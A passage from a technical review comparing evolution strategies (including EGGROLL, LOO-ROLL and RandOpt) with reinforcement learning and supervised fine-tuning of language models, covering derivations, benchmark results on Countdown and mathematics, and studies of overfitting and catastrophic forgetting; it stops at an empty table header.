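where $p_\theta(w)$ is a normal distribution of weights centred on $\theta$, proportional to $e^{-\lVert w-\theta\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}$. Changing $\theta$ moves this distribution but leaves the reward of each particular $w$ as it was. The identity behind the policy gradient, $\nabla p = p\,\nabla\log p$, therefore applies again:

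$$\nabla J_\sigma(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{w\sim p_\theta}\left[R(w)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(w)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[R(w)\,\frac{w-\theta}{\sigma^2}\right] = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[R(\theta+\sigma\varepsilon)\,\varepsilon\right]$$

The last step uses $w = \theta + \sigma\varepsilon$. In effect, ES is a policy gradient in which the action is a complete set of weights instead of a token. Averaging $R_n\varepsilon_n$ over the copies estimates the expectation on the right, and Qiu and colleagues absorb the factor $1/\sigma$ into the learning rate.

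Standardising the scores changes the estimate only slightly. The mean score acts as a baseline, and dividing by the standard deviation rescales each step. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (Kaya and Hashemi, 2026) compared the average updates with and without standardisation for a related version of ES, and found a cosine similarity of 0.9997, where 1 means they point in the same direction.

The derivation never differentiates $R$, so the reward can be discontinuous. Suppose an answer is right when a single weight is above 0 and wrong otherwise, and the weight is currently −0.001. A tiny change in the weight doesn't change the reward, so the reward's ordinary gradient is zero. But with $\sigma = 0.001$, about 16 per cent of the altered copies have a weight above 0 and answer correctly. Raising the original weight by 0.0001 increases that share to 18 per cent, which gives ES a nonzero slope to follow.

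Averaging also favours broad regions of good weights over narrow peaks, because weights whose neighbours score poorly have a low $J_\sigma$ even if they score well themselves.

### Noise in the weights and noise at each token

In reinforcement learning, every sampled token adds noise to the gradient estimate, so longer responses make it noisier. ES with greedy decoding makes its only random choice when it changes the weights, before the response begins, so the noise in its estimate does not depend on the response's length.

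Qiu and colleagues' main argument for ES is that it does not need to divide a single late reward among the tokens of a response. ES still has the problem of assigning credit among the weights, because a copy's score does not show which of its billions of noise values helped.

ES counters exposure bias the same way reinforcement learning does, because each copy continues its own text and scores higher if it recovers well from its mistakes. The noise is always centred on the current weights, so a standard ES run needs no importance ratios.

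But ES is on-policy only when the copies are scored on text they write themselves, and it works equally well with fixed text. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, used it to repair a language model after compressing its weights to 8-bit integers. They scored each copy by how closely its next-token probabilities matched the original model's on reference solutions from GSM8K. The copies wrote no text, so the training was off-policy and had the same exposure bias as teacher forcing.

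The remaining arguments for ES are practical. ES never runs backpropagation, which works backwards through a network to find the derivative for every weight. Processors sharing the work need to exchange only seeds and scores, a few hundred bytes per round for 30 copies, whereas the gradient of a 7-billion-parameter model takes up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per number. ES can also train models that have no useful derivatives, such as those with integer weights.

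### From control tasks to language models

Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel developed evolution strategies in the 1960s and 1970s. In 2017 Salimans and colleagues applied them to deep networks that played games and controlled simulated robots, with results comparable to those of reinforcement learning. They also introduced the exchange of seeds and scores between processors. Their networks, and those in the work that followed, had at most a few million weights.

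In 2019 Vemula and colleagues found that the number of samples needed to explore in weight space grows with the square of the number of weights. For exploring through actions, it grows with the fourth power of the number of steps but does not depend on the size of the network. This seemed to rule out ES for models with billions of weights, so some researchers applied it only to a network's last layer or to a small set of added weights.

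MeZO, which Malladi and colleagues published in 2023, altered all the weights of a language model. At each step, it compared the loss after small moves forwards and backwards along one random direction. This needed little more memory than running the model. MeZO's main use was supervised fine-tuning, where the loss is smooth and the text is fixed. Sarkar and colleagues describe the results of this line of work as comparable to ordinary fine-tuning, while Qiu and colleagues say that MeZO did no better than other baselines.

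### Results on puzzles and mathematics

Qiu and colleagues first tested ES on Countdown. They used the same settings for every model and gave the reinforcement learning runs the same total number of scored responses. These are the accuracies, in per cent, from the first version of their paper:

| Model | Before training | PPO | Best GRPO run | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
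| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.7 | 14.2 | 14.8 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 10.0 | 20.1 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.2 | 55.1 | 54.2 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.4 | 11.2 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.2 | 35.3 | 39.4 | 51.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

ES scored highest in every row. The revised version of the paper adds GRPO and Dr. GRPO runs made with VERL, a widely used training library, which raise the best reinforcement learning score for Qwen2.5 3B to 43.8 per cent. ES is still well ahead at 60.5 per cent, but the gap has shrunk from 28 points to 17, so part of the original difference came from the choice of baseline. The VERL runs used standard settings for mathematics, and tuning them for Countdown might narrow the gap further.

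In mathematics, ES and reinforcement learning performed about equally well. Qiu and colleagues used ES to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the harder problems in MATH and compared it with three published models trained with PPO, GRPO and Dr. GRPO. ES was competitive on all five tests, which included MATH-500 and AIME 2024. However, they had no separate validation set and chose the ES checkpoints by their scores on these same tests, which biases the comparison in favor of ES. Another limitation is that one of the published models was trained on different problems.

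ES produced large gains on two kinds of puzzle that the models could hardly solve at first. In ARC-AGI, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must find the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other. Qwen2.5 14B had to write this rule as a Python function, and its score rose from 0.2 to 29.5 per cent after 1,500 rounds, with 50 copies of the model in each round. On 4×4 Sudoku, Qwen2.5 3B rose from 2.5 to 69.5 per cent (an appendix gives 2 and 66.5).

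Neither puzzle has a matched reinforcement learning run, so these results show that ES works on them but not that it works better than reinforcement learning. Starting scores this low can also have simple causes. In the paper's one Sudoku example, the model before fine-tuning copied the sample grid that the prompt gave to illustrate the format.

Other teams found a much smaller gap between ES and GRPO. Ba and colleagues trained with each method for one or two passes over the data, using the same estimated amount of computation for both. The table shows average accuracy (%) with one response per problem. The first three rows are averages over six tests in different subjects, and the last row is an average over four mathematics tests.

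| Model | Training problems | Before training | GRPO | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | GSM8K | 41.0 | 42.9 | 41.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GSM8K | 44.1 | 47.1 | 45.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 60.1 | 61.0 | 59.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | DeepScaleR (harder mathematics) | 47.7 | 52.9 | 49.9 |

GRPO scored higher in every row, although ES did better when the model had 16 or 32 attempts at each problem. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) also reports similar accuracy for the two methods on the training tasks, even though ES moved the weights much farther.

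Even on Countdown, ES does not always do better than reinforcement learning. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) trained Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on the task with PPO, GRPO and ES. When they took the most common of 50 answers to each problem, all three methods reached about 79 per cent. The large advantage that Qiu and colleagues found therefore seems to depend on the model, the training settings and the test method. Together, these results suggest that ES can match reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, but they don't show that it generally does better.

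### Why thirty copies can steer billions of weights

Even a draw is surprising, because 30 scores say almost nothing about 7 billion separate weights. A simplified calculation shows how ES can work anyway. Suppose that over distances as short as $\sigma$ the reward changes in a straight line, with gradient $g$. Each copy's score then depends only on how far its noise points along $g$. Call this amount $u_n$. It has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so standardising the scores recovers it almost exactly and $Z_n \approx u_n$. The update along $g$ is therefore

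$$\alpha\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} Z_n u_n \;\approx\; \alpha\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} u_n^2 \;\approx\; \alpha$$

The update moves the weights by $\alpha$ in the right direction, whether the model has a thousand weights or 7 billion. In any other direction, the update is an average of 30 unrelated random numbers, with a typical size of $\alpha/\sqrt{30}$, or about $0.18\alpha$.

The trouble is that there are billions of other directions. Together they make the whole update about $\alpha\sqrt{7\times10^9/30}$ long, some 15,000 times the useful part. If the reward really were a straight line, this random movement would do no harm. In reality the reward curves. If it falls away with curvature $\lambda_i$ in direction $i$, the random movement costs on average

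$$\frac{\alpha^2}{2N}\sum_i \lambda_i$$

per round. The cost depends on the sum of the curvatures and not on the number of weights. If only 1,000 directions curve and the rest are flat, a larger model pays no more than a small one. If all 7 billion directions curved as much as those 1,000, the cost would be 7 million times higher, and 30 copies would be hopelessly few. The calculation also assumes exact scores. With few prompts, luck decides part of each score and the useful step is shorter.

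There is evidence that fine-tuning resembles the favourable case. Liang and colleagues (2026), as summarised by Gan and Isola, found that a few directions account for most of the improvement in reward when a language model is fine-tuned. Qiu and colleagues compared their models' weights before and after Countdown training. For most models, the changes were almost indistinguishable from a random walk, even though accuracy had risen by tens of points.

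### Good solutions near the pretrained weights

Gan and Isola studied the same puzzle by measuring how often random noise improves a model without any training. They added noise with $\sigma = 0.001$ to Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and counted the copies that beat the original by a given margin. The share of such copies rose steadily with model size. Noise that helped with one task, such as arithmetic, often hurt another, such as chemistry.

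If good copies are common, guessing can find them. Gan and Isola's method, RandOpt, makes thousands of altered copies of a model, keeps the 50 that score best on training problems, and takes a majority vote among their answers. It never updates the weights. With 2,000 copies of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct spread over 200 processors, it reached 70 per cent on Countdown in 3.2 minutes. With the same training compute, it mostly matched or beat PPO, GRPO and ES. That comparison favours RandOpt because it used 50 answers per question, while PPO and GRPO used one. RandOpt's best single copy did much worse than the vote.

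Some of the improvement from adding noise to the weights is trivial, because it comes from fixing the format of answers. On GSM8K, RandOpt raised Qwen2.5 3B to 86.7 per cent. Of that score, 19.0 points came from questions that the original model had solved but answered in the wrong format, and 12.3 came from questions it had got wrong. Much of GRPO's improvement came from formatting too. The same may be true of the improvement on the puzzles where Qiu and colleagues' models started near zero.

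The density of good copies explains RandOpt more directly than it explains ES. ES can work even if no copy beats the original, as long as the copies' scores differ. A bad copy is as informative as a good one because the update moves the weights away from its noise. Both methods still depend on small random changes having large and varied effects on task performance.

Ba and colleagues tested whether larger models need fewer copies, as these findings suggest. They trained three Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K with different population sizes (the number of copies in a round). The table gives the average training reward, smoothed over time, after 300 updates.

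| Model | 8 copies | 16 copies | 32 copies | 64 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.442 | 0.494 | 0.525 | 0.529 |
| 1.5B | 0.828 | 0.839 | 0.845 | 0.844 |
| 3B | 0.890 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.903 |

The smallest model gained a lot from more copies, and with only eight, its reward fell during training. For the two larger models, 16 copies did nearly as well as 64. But these models started much closer to a perfect score, so there was less room for a difference to show, and three sizes are weak evidence of a trend.

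In a matched run, Ba and colleagues also got higher training rewards with standardised scores than with raw ones. No baseline is subtracted from raw scores, so the part that all the copies' scores share only adds noise, as it does in reinforcement learning without a baseline.

The size of the noise, $\sigma$, needs more care. Ba and colleagues say the search can settle in a poor local optimum if $\sigma$ is too small. The copies stop working if it is too large. Kaya and Hashemi found that raising $\sigma$ from 0.001 to 0.004 cut the average reward by 70 to 100 per cent in models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters.

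### Memory and compute compared with GRPO

ES needs less memory than GRPO because it stores the weights and one layer of noise, while GRPO also stores a gradient, the optimiser's data and many of the network's intermediate results for backpropagation. For a model with 14 billion parameters, the weights take 28 gigabytes at 16 bits each, and the gradient takes another 28. Adam, the usual optimiser, keeps two running averages per weight, which take 112 gigabytes at 32 bits. Sarkar and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 32 processors with ES and report that GRPO would not fit in the same setting. GRPO also needs less memory when it trains a small low-rank adapter instead of all the weights, so the advantage of ES is greatest when every weight has to change.

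Ba and colleagues estimate the computation per response by counting passes through the network. For a model with $P$ parameters and a response of $L$ tokens, a forward pass takes about $2PL$ arithmetic operations and a backward pass about $4PL$. An ES response needs one forward pass. A GRPO response needs a forward pass through the model, another through the reference model for the KL penalty, and a backward pass:

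$$\text{ES: } 2PL \qquad\qquad \text{GRPO: } 2PL + 2PL + 4PL = 8PL$$

By this count, 32 copies in ES take as much computation as eight responses per prompt in GRPO. Qiu and colleagues matched the number of responses instead, so their ES runs used about a quarter as much computation as GRPO runs with a KL penalty.

The ratio in time can be quite different. Most of the time goes into generating responses, and GRPO has an advantage there because all its responses come from the same weights, which a processor can load once and use for hundreds of responses at once. In the basic version of ES, every copy has its own weights. Qiu and colleagues kept their processors busy by giving each copy hundreds of prompts, which works for 30 copies but not for thousands.

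### EGGROLL: cheaper noise

Sarkar and colleagues removed this bottleneck with a method called EGGROLL. Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices. For a matrix $W$ with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, EGGROLL replaces the $mn$ independent noise values with a product of two thin matrices:

$$E = \frac{1}{\sqrt{r}}\,A B^{\top}$$

where $A$ has $m$ rows, $B$ has $n$ rows, and both have only $r$ columns. The rank $r$ is often 1, in which case $A$ and $B$ are single columns $a$ and $b$. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix then needs 8,192 random numbers per copy instead of 16.8 million. For an input $x$, the altered layer computes

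$$(W + \sigma ab^{\top})\,x = Wx + \sigma a\,(b^{\top}x)$$

Most of the computation is in $Wx$, which uses the same weights for every copy, so a processor can handle all the copies together. Each copy then needs only one dot product and one multiplication of a column by a number. EGGROLL runs at up to 91 per cent of the speed of generating text alone, and with large populations it trained billion-parameter models over a hundred times faster than ES with ordinary noise.

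Each copy's noise is low-rank, but the update adds up the noise of all the copies, so its rank can be much higher. With rank-1 noise and at least 4,096 copies, the update to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix can have full rank.

Sarkar and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on Countdown with EGGROLL and with GRPO, for the same length of time on one processor. EGGROLL scored 35 per cent and GRPO 23 per cent. EGGROLL could run 1,024 responses in parallel, compared with 64 for GRPO. After 12 hours of training with EGGROLL, a 14-billion-parameter model improved from 13 to 30 per cent on AIME 2024 and from 7 to 33 per cent on AIME 2025. Both models belong to the RWKV family, which suits large populations because it uses a fixed amount of memory per response, however long the text is. With Qwen models, which use the more common transformer design, EGGROLL performed about as well as GRPO.

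### What rank-one noise costs

Kaya and Hashemi worked out in September 2026 how much EGGROLL loses by restricting the noise. One possible loss is accuracy in the estimate. If the reward is a straight line and the program averages over $N$ random directions, the expected squared error, relative to the squared length of the gradient, is

$$\frac{1}{N}\left[mn + 1 + \frac{2(m+n+1)}{r}\right]$$

The formula for ordinary noise is the same but without the last term. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and rank 1, that term adds 0.098 per cent to the error. In a test on 16 × 16 blocks of Qwen3-0.6B, the measured increase was 26.4 per cent, compared with the 25.7 per cent that the formula predicts.

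The average update may also point the wrong way, because the derivation of the ES gradient assumes normally distributed noise, and a product of two normal variables is not normally distributed. Kaya and Hashemi constructed a reward function with a peak that rank-one EGGROLL moves away from and rank-two EGGROLL moves towards. But the discrepancy is zero when the reward is a quadratic function of the weights, and for small noise it shrinks in proportion to $\sigma^2/r$. In the Qwen3 blocks, the average update had a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the backpropagation gradient at every rank they tried. Rank 8 made each round 12 to 25 per cent slower and did not reliably improve the reward, so the theoretical fault seems harmless at the usual noise level.

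### LOO-ROLL: one evaluation per direction

The same analysis exposed a larger inefficiency. EGGROLL tests each random direction twice, once by adding the noise and once by subtracting it, and uses the difference between the two scores. This cancels whatever the two scores have in common, such as the difficulty of the prompts. Kaya and Hashemi's method, LOO-ROLL, tests each direction once and subtracts the average score of all the other copies, as RLOO does with responses:

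$$\hat g = \frac{1}{N\sigma}\sum_{n=1}^{N} E_n\left(F_n - \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq n}F_j\right)$$

where $F_n$ is the score of copy $n$. Since the programs also standardise the scores, this is essentially the update of Qiu and colleagues with low-rank noise. Ba and colleagues had already found no benefit from paired tests on GSM8K. They point out that two altered models soon write different text, so their scores share less than they would on fixed text.

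LOO-ROLL can test twice as many directions with the same number of evaluations, which halves the squared error of the estimate. Kaya and Hashemi then compared full training runs with five random seeds each. Accuracy is in per cent, and the last column is in percentage points.

| Model and test | EGGROLL | LOO-ROLL, same running time | LOO-ROLL's lead with the same number of evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
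| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 38.1 | 63.0 | −4.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 65.9 | 80.0 | −1.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, GSM8K | 71.2 | 79.1 | −0.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, MATH-500 | 44.7 | 52.8 | +0.6 |

LOO-ROLL gained a great deal when it used its savings for more updates (middle column), but almost nothing when it used them to test twice as many directions per update (last column). Testing twice as many directions halved the noise in the estimate, so the small gain fits the idea that most of the noise falls in directions that don't affect the reward.

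Given equal time, LOO-ROLL was significantly better than EGGROLL in 11 of the 14 settings, or nine after a correction for testing many settings at once, and never significantly worse. The size of the gains depends partly on when the runs stopped. On MATH-500, the 14-billion-parameter model completed 523 updates with LOO-ROLL and 200 with EGGROLL in about 29 hours. EGGROLL was evidently still improving at that point, so the comparison measures how fast each method learns, not the best score it can reach. Halving the evaluations would account for only about 400 updates in that time, so some of the extra speed must have another source.

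### Why ES suits fine-tuning better than pretraining

The small populations that work in fine-tuning fail when a network starts from random weights. Sarkar and colleagues used EGGROLL to pretrain a small language model that computes entirely in 8-bit integers, with populations from 2 to 1,048,576. A population of 2, comparable to MeZO, did far worse than the larger ones on the same data. The largest population reached a loss of 3.40 bits per byte of text (lower is better), compared with 3.58 for a transformer of similar dimensions trained with backpropagation, but it used about 180 times as many processor hours. The networks also differed in design, and the transformer was trained with plain gradient descent instead of Adam, so its score is not a strong benchmark.

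Gan and Isola's experiments suggest that pretraining helps explain the difference, because it makes useful alternative networks reachable through small random weight changes. On networks without pretraining, RandOpt scored close to zero at every model size. Gan and Isola also trained tiny networks to continue curves such as straight lines, sine waves and square waves. Small random changes to an untrained network barely affected its output. After training on all the curve types, similar changes produced many different plausible continuations, and some fitted a new line better than the trained network did without them.

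Pretraining also provides a much richer signal than a verifier does. Each token of text has its own loss, and backpropagation uses those losses to compute a derivative for every weight, with about twice the compute of the forward pass. ES reduces the same text to one score per copy of the model. By Kaya and Hashemi's formula, the error in its gradient estimate stays larger than the gradient until the number of copies approaches the number of weights. Fine-tuning can work despite that error when only a few directions matter, but a network that hasn't yet learned language has to change in a great many directions at once.

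## Which methods overfit and which forget

A model overfits when it does much better on its training problems than on new problems of the same kind. It forgets when training on one task makes it worse at others. Suppose a model trains on 200 Countdown puzzles. If it then solves 95 per cent of those puzzles but only 60 per cent of new ones, it has overfitted. If it solves 75 per cent of both, but its MMLU score has dropped from 77 to 70 per cent, it has forgotten without overfitting. Telling the two apart requires scores on the training problems, on new problems of the same kind and on unrelated tests.

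### Overfitting to a small training set

Supervised fine-tuning keeps raising the probability of each reference token towards 1, so repeated passes over a small dataset can teach a model the exact wording. In GRPO, the model samples new responses in each pass, and a problem stops affecting the weights once every sampled response to it is correct. Both differences suggest that reinforcement learning should overfit less.

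The limited evidence is consistent with this. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on only 200 problems from each of four tasks. They saw no overfitting after 20 passes with GRPO or 300 updates with ES. Ren and colleagues' eight-pass runs showed that repetition is not always harmful in supervised training either. The methods differ more clearly in how much they forget.

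### Trade-off curves for learning and forgetting

A method that learns less also tends to forget less, so comparing one run of each method can mislead. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) therefore trained dozens of models with each method, varying settings such as the learning rate. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 3B Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. The solutions used for supervised training in mathematics and chemistry came from stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o. The reinforcement learning runs used a reward of 1 or 0 and no KL penalty.

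They measured forgetting in the language models with six tests, including MMLU, HellaSwag and IFEval, and tested the robot model on opening and closing drawers. For each method, they drew a curve through the models with the best combinations of new and old abilities. Reinforcement learning improved the new task with almost no loss on the old ones, whereas supervised training worsened the old tasks as it improved the new one. In mathematics, even a small gain from supervised training came with a large loss. Supervised training on chemistry showed the same trade-off in models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

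A lower test score can reflect a change in how the model formats its answers, so Shenfeld and colleagues also compared the models' internal representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs before and after training. On a scale where 1 means the representations are arranged the same way, the reinforcement learning model scored 0.94 and a supervised model with similar accuracy on the new task scored 0.56.

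### KL divergence as a predictor of forgetting

To find out what determines forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues built a toy task that they could run hundreds of times. A small network is given a picture of a handwritten digit and must output any digit of the same parity, so for a picture of a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct. They first trained the network jointly on this task and on recognising pictures of clothing. They then trained it on the digits alone and used its accuracy on clothing to measure how much it had forgotten.

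The best predictor was the KL divergence between the base model and the fine-tuned model on the new task's prompts. One curve fitted the results of both supervised and reinforcement learning. Its $R^2$, the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for, was 0.96. In the language models it was 0.71, which Shenfeld and colleagues attribute to noisier measurements. Other measures did worse in the toy task:

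| Change between the base model and the fine-tuned model | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, averaged over the base model's answers | 0.96 |
| KL divergence, averaged over the new model's answers | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance between their answers | 0.80 |
| Size of the weight change, three measures | 0.34–0.58 |
| Change in internal activations, two measures | 0.52–0.55 |

They also tested a popular explanation, that reinforcement learning forgets less because it changes only a few weights. The other weights stayed the same because of rounding. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, a very small update can round to no change. Training with 32-bit numbers changed weights throughout the model and gave the same performance.

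### A worked example with three answers

Suppose a base model answers a question with A 60 per cent of the time, B 30 per cent and C 10 per cent, and only B and C are right. Removing A and rescaling the rest gives B 75 per cent and C 25 per cent. Both are now 2.5 times as likely, so the KL divergence of the new model from the base model is $\log 2.5 = 0.92$ nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Supervised training on a dataset that always gives C would also make the model always right, but would move it $\log 10 = 2.30$ nats from the base model.

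These figures average over the new model's answers. Shenfeld and colleagues do the same in their theory, but their best predictor averages over the base model's answers. Averaged that way, both results are infinite, because the base model often answers A and the new models never do. Real models never give an answer a probability of exactly zero, so the last three rows of the table give A a probability of 1 per cent.

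| Model | A | B | C | KL, new model's answers | KL, base model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| Reweighted by reward | 0% | 75% | 25% | 0.92 | Infinite |
| Labels always say C | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2.30 | Infinite |
| Reweighted, nearly finished | 1% | 74% | 25% | 0.86 | 2.09 |
| Labels say C, nearly finished | 1% | 1% | 98% | 2.16 | 3.25 |
| Ordinary gradient steps | 1% | 95% | 4% | 1.02 | 2.20 |

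Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, policy-gradient training ends at the always-correct model closest to the starting model. Their proof treats training as repeated rounds of discarding wrong responses and fitting the model to the rest. It assumes that each fit is nearly perfect and that the set of possible models has a geometric property that neural networks generally lack.

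Ordinary gradient steps fall short of this ideal even in the example. If each answer has its own adjustable score, B's score rises faster than C's because the model samples B more often. The last row shows the model when it is right 99 per cent of the time. It is much closer than the model trained on C, though not the closest possible.

Supervised training can also reach the closest model if the labels have the right proportions, which in the example are three quarters B and one quarter C. Shenfeld and colleagues calculated such labels for the toy task, and supervised training on them forgot even less than reinforcement learning. Supervised training on responses from a model already trained with reinforcement learning matched that model's trade-off. Forgetting therefore depends on how far the labels move the model from its original behaviour, rather than on the supervised loss itself.

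### Fresh samples, wrong responses and skipped problems

GRPO uses fresh responses and also lowers the probability of wrong ones, so either feature might protect old abilities. Shenfeld and colleagues separated them in the chemistry task with four methods:

| Source of the responses | Correct responses only | Correct and wrong responses |
|---|---|---|
| Current model | REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 | GRPO |
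| Stored, from other models | Supervised fine-tuning | SimPO, a method related to DPO |

Both methods that used fresh responses forgot less and stayed closer to the base model, so learning from wrong responses was not the main cause. Shenfeld and colleagues present this as evidence against *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (Lai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which they say credits negative examples. The June 2026 revision of that paper instead attributes the reduced forgetting to GRPO making no update when all responses to a problem score the same, whereas supervised training updates the model even on problems far beyond its ability.

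Lai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL 7B, a model that reads images and text, on seven question-answering datasets in sequence. Scores on these datasets ended an average of 10.4 points below their peaks with supervised training and 2.3 points below with GRPO. The MMLU-Pro score fell from 47.5 to 30.6 per cent with supervised training and rose to 48.3 with GRPO. But supervised training used a learning rate ten times higher, and GRPO learned some datasets less well. GRPO reached 41.3 per cent on questions about medical images, compared with 62.2 for supervised training. The MMLU-Pro score also fell to 35.4 per cent with ReMax, another on-policy method, so training on fresh responses does not always prevent forgetting.

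One of their own results is also hard to reconcile with their explanation. When they removed problems that the model rarely or never solved, the average drop from the peak grew from 2.3 to 4.5 points. If GRPO mostly skips such problems, removing them should have made little difference.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found a larger gap in text-only models. They trained each model on one of IFEval, MMLU or Countdown, then tested it on the other two, on MATH and on two safety tests. For supervised training, they used correct responses from Llama 3.3 70B. The table gives changes in percentage points.

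| Model and training task | Supervised: gain on the task | Supervised: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain on the task | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
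| Qwen2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference except when Llama models trained on IFEval, so the penalty was not the reason GRPO forgot little. REINFORCE, which has no baseline, learned less than GRPO in most cases but also forgot little.

Some of the drops in performance after supervised training look more like changed behaviour than lost knowledge. After supervised training on Countdown, Llama 3.1 8B's win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 41.6 per cent to zero. The model may have begun treating every request as a puzzle. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which a suitable prompt or a little retraining recovered abilities that had seemed lost.

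### Why mode-seeking training can preserve old abilities

Reverse KL is mode-seeking, so it might seem more likely than forward KL to abandon old abilities. Chen and colleagues examined this with bell curves, using one peak for old knowledge and another for the new task. If the model has only a single peak, it must move or stretch that peak to cover the new task. Reverse KL then forgets slightly more, losing 0.70 of the overlap with the old peak, compared with 0.64 for forward KL.

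A large language model is better represented by a distribution with several peaks than by one with a single peak. When Chen and colleagues used two peaks, reverse KL moved the peak nearer the new task and left the other almost unchanged. Forward KL also shifted probability away from the old peak, losing 0.12 of the overlap. But the advantage of reverse KL shrank when the new task was further away. This fits the idea that reinforcement learning is safest when the model can already do the task some of the time.

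### Stored samples from the model itself

Chen and colleagues also trained models on their own correct responses, sampled once before training, and the models forgot a great deal. After training on MMLU, Llama 3.2 1B lost 34.6 points on other tests, compared with 0.3 when trained with GRPO. Yet by Shenfeld and colleagues' theory, these responses are ideal labels, because discarding a model's wrong answers gives the always-correct distribution closest to the original model's.

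Overfitting could explain this. Each prompt had at most five stored responses, and supervised training pushes the model to reproduce those exact responses. The model can therefore end up far from the distribution that produced them, and its KL divergence from the base model was 39.3, compared with 4.1 for GRPO. Sampling new responses at the start of every pass removed most of the forgetting and worked at least as well as ordinary supervised training on the new task. Developers may therefore get much of the benefit without sampling new responses for every update.

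KL divergence was a weaker predictor of forgetting in these experiments, with a correlation of 0.52 across models, methods and tasks. The Llama model trained with GRPO on Countdown had a KL divergence of 70.6 and lost nothing on other tasks, while the one trained on its own stored MMLU responses had a KL divergence of 39.3 and lost 34.6 points. Responses to the two tasks differ in length and variety, so their KL values may not be comparable. The measure seems more useful for ranking runs on one task than for predicting forgetting across tasks.

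### Tests of the KL account in 2026

*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) made a more controlled comparison using distillation. On-policy and off-policy students trained with the same KL loss and the same learning rate, so only the source of the text differed. The on-policy students did not consistently forget less. The learning rate mattered much more, and with forward KL a low rate prevented most of the forgetting while reducing performance on the new task little or not at all. Chen and colleagues had found that a lower rate reduced both forgetting and learning, but their students learned from sampled responses rather than a teacher's probabilities.

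This result is evidence against the claim that fresh samples are enough to protect old abilities. It fits better with Shenfeld and colleagues' account, in which forgetting depends on which model training ends at. In distillation, the teacher determines that final model, whether the teacher or the student generates the text. In reinforcement learning, many possible final models earn full reward, and sampling from the current model favours one close to it.

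Another open question is why KL divergence on the new task should reveal anything about old tasks. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that the loss on an old task is limited by the KL divergence on that task's own prompts. A simple version of such a bound is

$$J_{\text{old}}(\pi_0) - J_{\text{old}}(\pi) \;\le\; R\,\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0 \parallel \pi)}$$

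where $\pi_0$ is the model before training, $J_{\text{old}}$ is the average reward on the old task, $R$ is the range of the reward, and the divergence covers whole responses to the old prompts. If answers are right or wrong and the divergence is 0.02, accuracy can fall by at most 10 percentage points. No such guarantee follows from the KL divergence on new prompts. According to the paper, limiting that divergence prevents forgetting only when the new data are close enough to the old.

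*Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) found that safety and helpfulness scores fell as fine-tuned models moved further from their base in KL divergence, with smaller losses in larger models. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) trained robot-control models on a sequence of tasks. Supervised training caused far more forgetting than reinforcement learning, which also needed a large pretrained model and a low-rank adapter to avoid it. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) assumes that KL divergence and forgetting are linked, and derives from this that self-distillation causes more forgetting when the teacher tends to give different correct answers from the base model, much like the labels that are always C.

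### Evolution strategies: similar accuracy, more forgetting

ES trains on text from close copies of the current model, so it might share the advantage of reinforcement learning. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, using 200 training problems per task. ES's accuracy on the training tasks was close to GRPO's in every case except Llama on Countdown. The table gives the highest accuracy in per cent.

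| Task | Qwen2.5 1.5B, ES | Qwen2.5 1.5B, GRPO | Llama 3.2 1B, ES | Llama 3.2 1B, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
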